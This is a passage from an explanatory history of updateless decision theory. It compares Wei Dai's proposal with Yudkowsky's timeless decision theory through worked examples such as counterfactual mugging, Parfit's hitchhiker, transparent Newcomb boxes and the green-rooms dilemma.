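An agent can't find these payoffs by running P, because P calls S, which would run P again, and so on forever. The agent has to reason about the program instead. A commenter on Dai's post suggested avoiding the regress by writing the forecast as a call to an "oracle", a black box that always returns the agent's future output. The agent would replace the oracle call with each option in turn, run the program, and choose the option with the best result. The commenter thought the forecast had to be labeled as an oracle call because Rice's theorem implies that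 no general procedure can find every place in a program where something equivalent to S occurs. Dai asked how an AI that met a real Predictor would know where to put the label. He thought an AI would have to use methods that sometimes give wrong answers, and so would need a way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

### Not updating is not the same as ignoring the observation

In this procedure, the agent never replaces its prior probabilities with probabilities conditional on X. The input only determines which of S's outputs the agent is choosing. Dai explains that if S finds that some of the programs it cares about never call it with input X and don't otherwise depend on its answer, it can leave them out of the comparison without setting their probabilities to zero and scaling up the rest.

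The sidewalk example, with 20 rainy mornings and 40 wet sidewalks in 100 days, shows how this differs from ignoring the observation. Suppose you lose 3 points of utility by carrying an umbrella and 10 by being out in the rain without one. Somebody who hasn't looked outside puts the chance of rain at 20%, so she expects to lose 2 points if she leaves the umbrella at home and 3 if she takes it, and she leaves it. Somebody who sees a wet sidewalk and updates puts the chance of rain at 50%, so he expects to lose 5 points if he leaves the umbrella and 3 if he takes it, and he takes it.

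An updateless agent that sees a wet sidewalk compares its possible outputs for the input "wet" across all 100 mornings. If it takes the umbrella, it loses 3 on 40 mornings, an average of 1.2 per morning. If it leaves the umbrella, it loses 10 on 20 mornings, an average of 2. Its losses on the other 60 mornings, when the input is "dry", are the same either way. So it takes the umbrella, without calculating that the chance of rain is now 50%.

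### When updating makes no difference

The same reasoning works whenever the agent's output on x has no effect in the worlds where it doesn't receive x. Let w be a possible world, P(w) its prior probability, and u(w, y) its utility if the agent returns y on the input x. An updateless agent maximises:

V(y) = sum over all worlds of P(w) × u(w, y)

We can split this into a sum over the worlds where the agent receives x and a sum over the worlds where it doesn't. In any world where it receives x, P(w) = P(x) × P(w | x), by the definition of conditional probability. So:

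V(y) = P(x) × [sum over worlds with x of P(w | x) × u(w, y)] + [sum over worlds without x of P(w) × u(w, y)]

The sum over worlds with x is the expected utility that an agent calculates after updating on x. If the output on x makes no difference to the worlds without x, the other sum is a constant, C:

V(y) = P(x) × E[u | x, y] + C

Multiplying the value of every option by the same positive number and adding the same constant doesn't change their order, so an agent chooses the same action whether or not it updates. In the umbrella example, P(x) is 0.4, so the updating agent's losses of 5 and 3 become 2 and 1.2.

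The updating agent in this derivation still counts all the logical consequences of its output. The result therefore doesn't reconcile Dai's theory with causal decision theory, which leaves out the link between the output and the forecast.

cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, gives an informal version of the argument: universes that contain copies of the agent with different information "only add a constant term" to what it is maximising. A reader of that post suggested that restricting attention to the programs that call S with the input X takes the place of Bayesian updating, and cousin_it agreed. However, cousin_it's explanation is that an agent's decision "cannot affect" those other universes, which is true only if nobody in them acts on a forecast of the decision.

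Drescher's transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem violates the condition, because the Predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The agent's output on the input "box B is full" therefore helps determine whether it ever receives that input, and how much money it gets otherwise. An agent following Dai's rule takes only box B. A TDT agent does too, because it recomputes the contents of the box for each option. TDT and UDT can therefore agree even when the condition fails.

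If the condition holds, an agent loses nothing by updating. One commenter on Dai's post suggested that Bayesian updating may be only an approximation, suitable when an agent's actions meet independence assumptions of this kind.

### The urn

Dai uses an urn to show that his theory can reproduce ordinary Bayesian predictions. The urn contains 5 red balls and 5 white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability, p, that the next ball will be red. The agent scores log p if the ball is red and log(1 − p) if it is white, so a confident mistake scores far below zero. The agent's input is the list of colours drawn so far, and it aims to maximise its average total score over all 10! (3,628,800) orders in which the balls could come out.

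Suppose the first ball was red. The agent receives the input "red" in half of the possible orders, 1,814,400 of them. In the other half the first ball was white, so its output on "red" has no effect on the score. The second ball is red in 806,400 of the orders that begin with red, and white in 1,008,000. The part of the average score that depends on p is therefore:

1/2 × [4/9 × log p + 5/9 × log(1 − p)]

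This is highest when p = 4/9, the proportion of red balls among the nine that remain. The factor of 1/2, the prior probability of a red first ball, doesn't affect the best value of p. An agent that updated on the first draw would also answer 4/9.

The same calculation works after any sequence of draws, so the best prediction is always the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. Dai prints a sample run in which the agent's first three predictions are 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375. After seven draws all the red balls are gone, so the agent predicts red with probability zero for each of the last three. Dai expects S to find this rule by deduction, but S could also generate random functions from histories to predictions, calculate each one's average score, and keep the best.

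It hardly matters in the urn example whether we call 4/9 a belief or just the agent's best output, but Yudkowsky pointed out a case where it does. Suppose a coin is tossed. If it lands tails, you wake up in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy of you wakes up in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake up in green rooms. If you wake up in a red room and think of yourself as a random draw from all the copies that wake up, you should be almost certain that the coin landed tails, because otherwise you would almost certainly have seen green. In Dai's theory, the output on "red" affects one room whichever way the coin landed, so an agent that cares equally about both rooms bets as if tails had a probability of 50%. Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite", although he thought they might have to accept it.

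### What takes the place of the causal graph

An agent that follows Dai's definition considers everything that follows logically from "S returns Y on the input X", which its mathematical intuition has to work out. The definition contains no causal graph, so the agent has no output node to set and nothing downstream to recompute.

Yudkowsky described TDT as splitting this mathematical intuition into parts. One part draws a causal graph, and another recomputes it for a given output. Pearl had explained how to do the recomputing, but Yudkowsky admitted that drawing the graph was "still magic". He conceded that an agent might not need a graph if it could run everything outside itself as a computer program.

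Dai's theory had no causal arrows to cut, so he needed another solution to Drescher's problem with the numbered actions, where an agent supposes that it will choose action 6 and infers that action 6 must be worth at least 7. Dai wrote a world program that calls S and pays the number of whichever action S returns. For each action, the agent substitutes that action for the call to S and reads off the payoff, so action 6 pays 6. Dai said that S isn't programmed to make the bad inference, but he acknowledged that he was assuming the mathematical intuition works by this kind of substitution.

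Yudkowsky thought this assumption needed justification. He imagined someone who chooses action 6, briefly loses his memory, and then learns from a trustworthy source what he chose. That person should conclude that he had calculated a higher expected utility for action 6 than for action 7. Supposing that one's output is action 6 must therefore permit fewer inferences than learning that it is. TDT removes the unwanted inferences by cutting the arrows, while Dai's definition relies on the mathematical intuition to exclude them.

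### Causal and evidential versions

After Yudkowsky summarised TDT in August 2009, Dai commented that Yudkowsky had specified a "causal" timeless decision theory, while Dai's own could be called "evidential". To evaluate a strategy T, Dai would provisionally assume as an axiom that S is logically equivalent to T, then recompute his logical uncertainties and expected utility. This seemed simpler to him, and he asked what advantage the causal approach had. He added that he knew very little of Pearl's work.

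In the notation used earlier, a TDT agent updates on the parts of its observation that are not downstream of its output, then uses P(o | do(output = a)). On Dai's evidential reading, a UDT agent uses P(o | S(x) = y), with prior probabilities not updated on x. An ordinary evidential agent also uses conditional probabilities, but it conditions on its physical act and on x.

Later descriptions of the original theory differ. *Logical counterfactuals are brittle use conditionals* cites Dai's comment as a sign that he first thought of UDT as evidential, whereas *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes the original mathematical intuition as taking "some sort of logical counterfactual". The 2009 definition fits both descriptions because it doesn't specify how the agent arrives at P_Y.

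Although Dai's agent conditions on its output, it doesn't repeat the evidential agent's mistake in a simple version of the chewing-gum problem. Suppose, as before, that half the population carries the gene. The world program tosses a coin to decide whether the agent is a carrier, calls S to decide whether it chews, and looks up the risk of death in the table. An ordinary evidential agent conditions on the fact that a particular person chews, which makes the gene more likely because most people who chew are carriers. Dai's agent conditions on a mathematical fact about S, which is equally true whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the chance of carrying the gene stays at 50% for both outputs. The agent calculates the same risks as a causal agent, so it chews.

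This program leaves out the gene's influence on people's choices, but the result is the same if we add that influence as a craving. Suppose carriers receive the input "craving" and non-carriers "no craving". The output for "craving" then affects only carriers, and the output for "no craving" affects only non-carriers. Chewing lowers the risk for both groups, so the agent chews whichever input it receives. This argument closely resembles Eells's tickle defence, with the craving as part of the input.

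The mistake could return if an agent were unsure about its own code. Suppose it knows that carriers and non-carriers run different programs and that the carriers' program recommends gum, but doesn't know which program is S. Assuming that S returns "chew" would then give it evidence that S is the carriers' program. A mathematical intuition that conditioned on the output in this way could treat abstaining as good news about the agent's genes.

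*Smoking Lesion Steelman* offers a variant of the smoking problem that causal decision theory solves correctly and an updateless form of evidential decision theory does not. The agent in this variant acts on preferences it doesn't know it has. A commenter objected that the same kind of ignorance can produce counterexamples to causal decision theory. Such agents are also a problem for TDT, since Yudkowsky had conceded that his formulation didn't cover agents that can't observe their own preferences. So the chewing-gum problem does not give TDT a clear advantage over Dai's theory, at least for agents that know their own code and preferences.

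### Two separate differences

Dai's proposal differs from TDT in that it neither updates nor uses a causal graph, but an agent could make either change without the other. Yudkowsky described a combination of TDT and UDT in which the agent never updates its weighting over all possible universes and has a causal graph for each one. It would set its output in every universe where its computation receives the same input, calculate what follows in each graph, and add up the weighted results. A reply in the August 2009 discussions also suggested that an updateless theory could use a causal graph that the agent had not updated, but added that deciding which computations are similar to one's own would still be a problem for logic, not causal graphs.

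The opposite combination is possible too. An agent could update on x and then condition on what S returns, like the updating agent in the derivation above. This gives four possibilities:

| | Sets a node in a causal graph | Conditions on a statement about S |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on the observation | TDT | The updating agent in the derivation |
| Does not update | Yudkowsky's combination of TDT and UDT | UDT, on Dai's evidential reading |

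TDT and UDT are in opposite corners of the table, so when they disagree about a case, we can't tell which difference is responsible without checking what the other two kinds of agent would do. Yudkowsky wondered whether giving up updating might remove the difference between the causal and evidential versions, but said he wasn't yet sure it would.

### What Dai left open

When Yudkowsky suggested that Dai had found a reflectively consistent decision algorithm, Dai replied that his proposal still had "huge gaps". His post identifies two major open problems.

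The agent's mathematical intuition must assign probabilities to claims such as "if S returns Y on this input, the Predictor's routine will return 'one box'". Dai had no systematic way to assign these probabilities, and McAllister's formal version takes the mathematical intuition, M, as given. Dai also called expected utility a "temporary placeholder" because he didn't know whether maximising it was the right way to deal with mathematical uncertainty.

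This gap affects what the theory recommends. Suppose the Predictor uses a forecasting routine that looks nothing like S, and the agent's mathematical intuition treats the routine's result as independent of S's output. The agent then assigns the same probability to a full box for every output, calculates that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, and does so. It has followed Dai's formula exactly, because the formula leads to one-boxing only if the mathematical intuition treats the forecast as dependent on the output.

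The other open problem is how to translate a person's preferences into preferences about programs. The short program for Newcomb's problem has a variable called "money", so the agent's preferences are easy to specify. A program for the physical universe would not have labels for the things people care about. If the translation is wrong, an agent could follow the rule perfectly and still produce a result nobody wanted.

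Dai posed both problems in their most general form by suggesting that a decision theory should, by default, cover every mathematical structure. He argued that we can't rule out that all these structures exist, or that we care about some of them whether they exist or not. The agent's preferences might then be a utility function over combinations of sentences in formal set theory. One commenter asked why he was making the problem harder before solving it for simple, finite worlds. Dai answered that he wanted people to see that a lot of work was left to do.

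## Where updating changes the recommendation: counterfactual mugging and related cases, 2009 to 2012

Updating makes no difference as long as an agent's response to an observation has no effect in worlds where it doesn't make that observation. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (March 2009), published five months before Dai's post, describes a case where this condition fails. TDT updates and recommends keeping the money in Nesov's case, while UDT doesn't update and recommends handing it over.

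### Counterfactual mugging

Omega (the usual LessWrong name for a Predictor) tells you that it has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega never lies, and we assume for now that it always predicts correctly. You will never meet it again, and your decision has no other consequences.

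With the probabilities that held before the toss, the two policies are worth:

- Paying on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.
- Refusing on tails: $0, because you lose nothing on tails and Omega gives you nothing on heads.

If you first update on the fact that the coin landed tails, heads has a probability of zero, and you get a different comparison:

- Paying: −$100.
- Refusing: $0.

The difference comes from the worlds where the agent doesn't receive the observation. The earlier derivation treated these worlds as adding a constant, but here they add 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 if the agent would pay on tails and zero if it would refuse. An agent that updates on tails leaves out this $5,000 and counts only the cost of paying.

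Nesov rules out some easy reasons for paying. You first hear about the game after the toss, so you couldn't have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 if you ever refused Omega, which would have made paying cheaper than refusing. Nor can you pay for the benefit of another version of yourself, because Nesov specifies that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly every branch of the universe. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a truly random toss would land both ways in different branches, so somebody very like you might be collecting the $10,000.

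Omega doesn't need to be a perfect Predictor. Suppose it is right with probability q, whatever you would do. Its forecast matters only on heads, so the policies are worth:

- Paying: 0.5 × q × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000q − $50.
- Refusing: 0.5 × (1 − q) × $10,000 = $5,000 − $5,000q.

Paying is better when $10,000q is more than $5,050, so Omega has to be right more than 50.5% of the time. At 99%, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing is worth $50. Because $100 is 1% of $10,000, a willingness to pay has to raise your chance of getting the $10,000 on heads by more than one percentage point. Omega's accuracy is irrelevant to someone who updates on tails, since paying then costs $100 regardless.

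### Dai's program for the case

Counterfactual mugging is the first worked example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai swapped the two sides of the coin, so in his version Omega asks for money on heads and gives it away on tails. Lightly tidied, his program is:

```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "give $100":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and omega_predict(S, "heads") == "give $100":
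        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

The agent starts with $100 and gives equal weight to its final balance in P("heads") and P("tails"). If S returns "give $100" on the input "heads", the agent ends up with $0 in one run and, assuming a perfect Omega, $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If S returns anything else, the agent has $100 in both runs. The difference is again $4,950, so S returns "give $100".

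An agent that receives the input "heads" can work out that it is not in P("tails"). It still takes P("tails") into account because the forecasting routine there depends on what S returns for "heads", even though S never runs in that world. Dai didn't write out the forecasting routine. The agent has to examine it to judge its accuracy, and Dai says the agent will pay if returning "give $100" makes a favourable forecast sufficiently more likely, which with these amounts means more than one percentage point more likely.

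### Why a TDT agent refuses

A TDT agent recomputes facts downstream of its output and keeps what it knows about everything else. In Nesov's version of the case, arrows run from the output node to the agent's act and to Omega's forecast, but not to the coin. The coin separately influences the money and determines whether the forecast matters.

When the agent hears that the coin landed tails, it fixes the coin at tails. It then sets its output to "pay" and recomputes the forecast, which becomes "would pay". But the forecast affects the money only on heads, so the agent calculates that paying would lose it $100, and refuses. If it chose its output before hearing the result, it would use the same graph to calculate an expected gain of $4,950 from paying, and would pay.

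TDT and UDT differ in whether they update and whether they use a causal graph, so we can use the other two kinds of agent described earlier to find which difference causes the disagreement. An agent that uses a causal graph but never updates, as in Yudkowsky's combination of TDT and UDT, gives heads and tails equal weight, calculates $4,950, and pays. An agent that updates on tails and then conditions on what S returns, without a causal graph, calculates −$100 and refuses. The disagreement therefore comes entirely from updating.

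Yudkowsky knew that TDT had trouble with this case. In July 2009 he listed a version with a $1,000 payment and a $1,000,000 prize, in which paying is worth $499,500 before the toss, among the problems he couldn't solve. He thought that paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, but the agent already knows how the coin landed when Omega asks for the money, and he had no formal way to make it decide as if it didn't. The following month, he wrote in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer as seemingly undefined, but under Yudkowsky's rule for facts that aren't downstream of the output, TDT refuses to pay.

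A TDT agent might still pay if it suspects that it is a simulation. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega forecasts the agent's choice by running an exact copy of the agent and telling the copy that the coin landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" then can't tell whether it is the original on tails or the copy on heads, so it has learned nothing about the coin. If it cares only about the original's money, paying is again worth $4,950. But if Omega can forecast the choice without running a copy, the agent knows that it is the original and refuses. A UDT agent pays however Omega makes its forecast, provided that it recognises that the forecast depends on its output.

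### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In counterfactual mugging, the agent observes the result of a coin flip that its output could not have affected, whereas in Parfit's hitchhiker, it observes that it has reached the city, which happened only because the driver expected it to pay him $100. What a TDT agent does in the city depends on how it treats this observation, and people have used the name TDT for two procedures.

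Under Yudkowsky's own rule, from *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, the agent recomputes the rescue even though it has already happened. Later summaries often use a simpler formula, P(o | x, do(output = a)), in which the agent conditions on its whole observation, x, and then sets its output.

Suppose that the agent values its life at $1,000,000. An agent in the city that follows Yudkowsky's description makes this comparison:

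- Paying: the driver would have foreseen it and rescued the agent, so the result is worth $999,900.
- Refusing: the driver would have foreseen it and left the agent in the desert, so the result is worth $0.

An agent that conditions on everything it has perceived treats the rescue as settled. Paying is then worth $999,900 and refusing is worth $1,000,000, so it would refuse. The driver predicts this and leaves it in the desert, as he does evidential and causal agents.

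The two procedures also recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes when the agent sees a million dollars in box B. An agent following Yudkowsky's rule recomputes the box's contents and takes only box B. An agent that conditions on seeing a full box takes both boxes, as an evidential agent does, to gain the extra $1,000.

| | UDT | TDT as Yudkowsky describes it | TDT conditioning on everything observed |
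|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Transparent boxes, box B full | Takes only B | Takes only B | Takes both |

TDT may therefore fail in Parfit's hitchhiker under the simpler formula but not under the theory Yudkowsky set out in 2009. Both versions of TDT give the same answer in counterfactual mugging, so that case is the clearest test of TDT against UDT.

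### What changes if the Predictor can make mistakes

If the driver is never wrong, an agent can't be in the city and refuse to pay. An agent that conditions on everything it has observed then can't evaluate refusing, because supposing that its output is "refuse" gives its own observation a probability of zero and leaves the conditional probability undefined. Even a tiny chance of error makes it defined, because the driver then rescues a few people who will refuse. The formula then recommends keeping the $100.

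UDT faces a related puzzle with perfect Predictors, because we may want to know what an agent would do in the city even though no agent of that kind ever gets there. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018) proposes taking the observations of an agent that could consistently be in the city, giving them to one that couldn't, and treating the second agent's response as what it would have chosen. Dai's formulation already allows this, because the agent's observation is a string of bits, and S can return an output even for a string that no world produces.

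A UDT agent reasons the same way when the driver is imperfect, but the expected values change. If the driver is right with probability q, a policy of paying is worth q × $999,900 and a policy of refusing is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000. Paying is better if the driver is right more than about 50.0025% of the time. At 99%, paying is worth $989,901 and refusing is worth $10,000.

Mistakes cause more trouble for Yudkowsky's version of TDT, as a variant of the transparent boxes from Drescher's book *Good and Real* illustrates. The Predictor errs 1% of the time, and it fills box B only if it expects the agent to leave box A behind whether box B looks full or empty. Suppose the agent finds box B empty. Before it looked, the policies had these values:

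- Always leave box A: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Leave box A if box B is full, and take both if it is empty: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990.

A UDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing. Drescher recommends this too, and has pointed out the similarity to counterfactual mugging. In both cases the agent gives up a small sum for the sake of a much larger one that it would have received if a random event had turned out differently. In Drescher's case, that event is the Predictor's mistake.

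Yudkowsky's rule doesn't give a clear answer here. The agent recomputes the contents of box B, because they depend on its output, but keeps what it knows about the random event that makes the Predictor err, because that event doesn't depend on its output. If the agent already expects to leave box A, it can infer from the empty box that the Predictor made a mistake, and then it gains nothing by leaving box A. If it thinks it is equally likely to choose either policy, the empty box gives it no information about whether the Predictor made a mistake. It then calculates that box B would have had a 99% chance of being full if its output were to leave box A, so it leaves box A.

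The hitchhiker could reason in the same way about a driver who is right 99% of the time. If it had been more than about 99% sure that it would refuse to pay, it would conclude in the city that the driver had probably misjudged it, and would keep the $100. So when Predictors are fallible, TDT's recommendation can depend on what the agent already believed about its own choice.

### The argument from self-modification

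The main argument for not updating concerns an agent that can rewrite itself. Suppose a TDT agent expects to meet Omega tomorrow and can change its own code today, before the coin toss gives it anything to update on. If it leaves its code alone, it will refuse to pay if the coin lands tails. Omega will foresee this, so the agent will get nothing however the coin lands. If it turns itself into an agent that pays, its expected gain is $4,950, so it rewrites itself. TDT is therefore not reflectively consistent for agents that expect such offers. An agent that follows Dai's rule has no reason to rewrite itself, because it makes the same comparison after the toss as before it.

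Yudkowsky had used this kind of argument in TDT's favour, claiming in the abstract of his 2010 paper that an evidential or causal agent would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems. He excluded the prisoner's dilemma tournament for AIs from the problems that TDT should solve, but he can't easily exclude counterfactual mugging, because Omega responds only to what the agent would choose.

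One reply is that the argument covers only Omegas who reward payers. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined No-mega, who never asks for anything and gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

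Another commenter answered that once Omega appears, we know it exists, while No-mega remains very unlikely. A UDT agent can't give this answer, because the answer relies on updating. The agent has to compare how likely the two beings were before either appeared. A better defence is that an Omega who turns up and explains its offer had a higher prior probability than an unseen No-mega who happens to be watching. That seems reasonable, but it means whether the agent should pay depends on its prior and not just on the offer.

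The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection to the claim that one-boxers do better overall. That claim assumes that one-boxers and two-boxers get different results only in Newcomb problems. He describes another situation, "Newcomb's Revenge", to show that this assumption is wrong.

The argument from self-modification is also limited by timing, as Yudkowsky noticed when he considered a causal agent that can rewrite itself at 7am. The agent would start to reason like a TDT agent about Predictors that examine its code after 7am, but it would still reason causally about any forecast made before then, because changing its code can't physically affect the past.

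A TDT agent that rewrites itself would have a similar limitation. It would gain by no longer updating on future coin tosses, but it would see no benefit in paying for a toss it already knew it had lost. In Nesov's story, the agent first hears about the game after losing the toss, so the argument gives it no reason to pay unless it had already rewritten itself to prepare for offers of this kind. Dai's agent pays whether or not it had a chance to prepare. The argument shows that TDT is unstable, but an agent that fixed the instability by rewriting itself would not arrive at Dai's full theory.

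### The objection that the other branch is not real

The main objection to paying is that the agent knows which world it is in. The coin has landed tails, Omega will not come back, and handing over $100 achieves nothing. A UDT agent still gives weight to $10,000 that it knows nobody will receive. Schwarz takes a similar view of the transparent boxes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he holds that it is rational to take both, even though people who take only one end up richer.

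A commenter on Nesov's post defended paying by imagining that Omega says something different: "I would have given you $10,000, but I simulated asking you for $100, and you refused." You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. He argued that if you want to be the sort of person who does something in a certain situation, you had better do it when the situation arises. This is a good reason to want the disposition before the toss, but someone who refuses can agree with that and still deny that the disposition is worth acting on after the coin has landed tails. Causal theorists say much the same about people who cultivate a disposition to take one box.

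Another commenter offered an everyday comparison. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and one of them must win. You aren't at home, so your friend Bob buys a ticket for you for $100. The ticket loses, and Bob asks you to repay him. Several people agreed that you should, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others replied that you have a continuing friendship with Bob, and that he hadn't made your winnings conditional on your willingness to repay him. Both differences weaken the comparison, because Nesov excluded any future benefit and made the $10,000 depend entirely on what you would do on tails.

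Yudkowsky suggests picturing Omega as a regular part of the environment that often makes such offers. According to LessWrong's entry on the case, he argues that most people then say they would pay. But people who expect more offers may have an ordinary reason to pay, since paying now could improve their results in later rounds. The LessWrong Wiki notes that even causal decision theory seems to recommend paying if the game is repeated. Picturing Omega this way makes paying feel more natural, but it doesn't answer the objection to paying when the offer comes only once.

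Nesov himself wondered whether paying counts as "winning", the standard by which Yudkowsky judges decision theories. If 1,000 payers play the game, about 500 of them receive $10,000 and the rest lose $100, for a total gain of about $4,950,000, while 1,000 refusers receive nothing. But among the games that land tails, every refuser ends up $100 richer than every payer. Comparing winnings therefore can't show which policy wins until we decide whether to count the games that landed heads.

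LessWrong users later devised a variant that avoids this difficulty. On heads, Omega asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid on tails. On tails, Omega asks for $200, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid on heads. The amounts differ so that the agent can't assume it would make the same choice in both cases. An agent that always pays gets $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails. An agent that updates on the coin flip refuses in both cases and gets nothing, because its payment could only have earned it money if the coin had landed the other way.

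In this variant, agents that don't update do better however the coin lands, so they can't be accused of sacrificing actual money for imaginary money. The updating agent can still argue that Omega has already predicted what it would do if the coin had landed the other way, and that refusing saves $100 or $200 whatever the prediction was. People use the same reasoning to justify taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who rejects it there because two-boxers end up poor has a strong reason to reject it here. But paying in the original case remains harder to accept, since an agent who pays on tails does end up with less.

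Dai's framework lets us describe the original dispute as one about preferences. His agent has a single utility function that covers both runs, P("heads") and P("tails"), and learning how the coin landed doesn't change it. Someone who refuses to pay seems to care about both runs before the toss, but only about the one she is in afterwards. If her preferences do change, refusing is not a mistake by her later standards, although her earlier self would have paid almost $4,950 to prevent it.

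A defender of updating can add that the later self knows more, and that we usually trust the better-informed judgment. A defender of UDT can reply that this information harms an agent that will act on it. An agent that commits before hearing the result can expect $4,950, while one that hears it first and then decides by updating can expect nothing.

This is easier to accept when only $100 is at stake. Commenters on Nesov's post imagined an Omega who might have revealed how to build a safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, but who now wants you to murder 15 people. One said he would do it if Omega was trustworthy. Another replied that you are more likely to have gone insane than to have met such an Omega, and a third objected that this avoids saying what you should do if you are sane. Doubt about Omega's honesty is a good practical reason to refuse, but it doesn't solve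 the theoretical problem. If the benefit on heads is large enough and the agent is sure the offer is genuine, UDT recommends doing something terrible for a benefit the agent knows will never arrive.

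## Copies and policies, 2009 to 2011: why UDT came to choose a whole policy

In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays for the sake of a world it knows it is not in, and many people refuse for that reason. In September 2009, a month after Dai's post, Yudkowsky described an "updateless dilemma" where that reason doesn't apply. Both results of the coin toss are still possible when the agent decides, and nobody predicts anything, but updating still leads the agent to accept a bet that it would have wanted to refuse beforehand.

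### The green rooms

Twenty copies of you are about to wake in separate rooms. A binary digit of pi that you have never looked up serves as a coin and determines how many rooms are green. If the digit is 1 ("heads"), 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red ones. If it is 0 ("tails"), 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red ones. You wake in a green room. This is nine times as likely on heads as on tails, so if you update, your probability for heads rises from 50% to 90%.

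The experimenter now offers every copy in a green room the same bet. If they all accept, he will give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. You care equally about all the copies, so what matters to you is the total:

- Heads: 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12.
- Tails: 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52.

Before you wake, a policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20. After you wake and update, accepting seems to be worth 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60. You wanted your copies to refuse, but each of them now wants to accept. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent that foresaw this conflict would rewrite itself not to update on such evidence.

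If the copies were selfish, the explanation would be simpler. A selfish copy expects to lose $1 on average before it knows its room, but once it wakes in a green room it is sure to gain $1, so its interests have changed. One commenter argued that copies who play a game against each other should each try to win.

Yudkowsky ruled out this explanation with a version in which the agent only wants to maximise the number of paperclips. Accepting the bet creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. The agent values the bet at −1 paperclip before waking and at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 after updating, so its verdict reverses even though its goal stays the same.

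### How the agent counts the copies twice

Another commenter showed that the dilemma doesn't depend on copying people. Twenty people who reason alike each draw one marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red or the reverse, without seeing the others' marbles. Everyone who draws green is offered the bet on the same terms. Yudkowsky agreed that the two problems looked equivalent. He also agreed that someone who draws green should be 90% sure that the bucket was mostly green, so the fault can't lie in that probability alone.

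The earlier formula for when updating is harmless shows what goes wrong. Call one of the twenty people Alice, and suppose that everyone with a green marble accepts. The value of this policy has two parts:

- Alice draws green half the time, and the bet is then worth $5.60 on average. This contributes 0.5 × $5.60 = $2.80.
- Alice draws red from a mostly green bucket 5% of the time and from a mostly red bucket 45% of the time. This contributes 0.05 × $12 − 0.45 × $52 = −$22.80.

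The total is −$20, as before. Updating is harmless only if Alice's answer for "green" makes no difference when she draws red. Here it does make a difference, because other people then draw green and reason as she does. An agent that updates on drawing green leaves out the −$22.80 from the cases where it draws red.

The $5.60 is relevant to a narrower question, which is whether Alice should accept if the others are going to accept anyway. If she alone refused whenever she drew green, the group's expected loss would rise from $20 to $22.80, so she would be right to accept. Her mistake is to use the $5.60 while also treating her answer as everybody's. This counts the $12 gain on heads 18 times, once for each person who drew green, and the $52 loss on tails twice, although each would occur only once.

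The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each decider should take only a share of the responsibility, 1/18 on heads and 1/2 on tails. Somebody who has updated then values the bet at 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2 and refuses it. This agrees with the calculation before waking, which gives −$20, because −$20 divided by 10, the average number of people asked, is −$2. Yudkowsky initially reacted with "Ewwww", but the suggestion removes the double counting.

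There is also no conflict if the experimenter picks one of the twenty at random, offers the bet only if that person has a green marble, and acts on that answer alone. Accepting is then worth $2.80 beforehand and $5.60 afterwards.

A TDT agent makes the mistake of accepting. Its output doesn't affect the digit of pi or the colour of its room, so it keeps what it has learned about both and gives heads a probability of 90%. It also treats its output as determining what every copy in a green room says, so it calculates an expected value of $5.60 for accepting. Dai's original UDT refuses, because it weights the two possible worlds equally and works out what happens in each if S returns "accept" on the input "green".

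Yudkowsky found the argument against updating compelling, but he worried that an agent that gave up reasoning from its own observations would have to conclude that it was a Boltzmann brain. A Boltzmann brain is a brain that random motions of matter happen to assemble, complete with false memories. If the universe contains vastly more of these than ordinary brains, we may need to reason from our own observations to conclude that we aren't among them.

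Dai answered that a UDT agent wouldn't draw either conclusion. Its computation runs in both kinds of brain, and it would note only that most of the good it can do is near the ordinary brains. This is a reasonable guide to action, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know which kind of brain she has.

### Anthropic decision theory

Anthropic reasoning is reasoning about one's own place among possible observers. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, first circulated a decision theory for such cases in 2011. In the later version, *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017), he sets aside the question of what probabilities an observer should have on waking and asks only what she should do.

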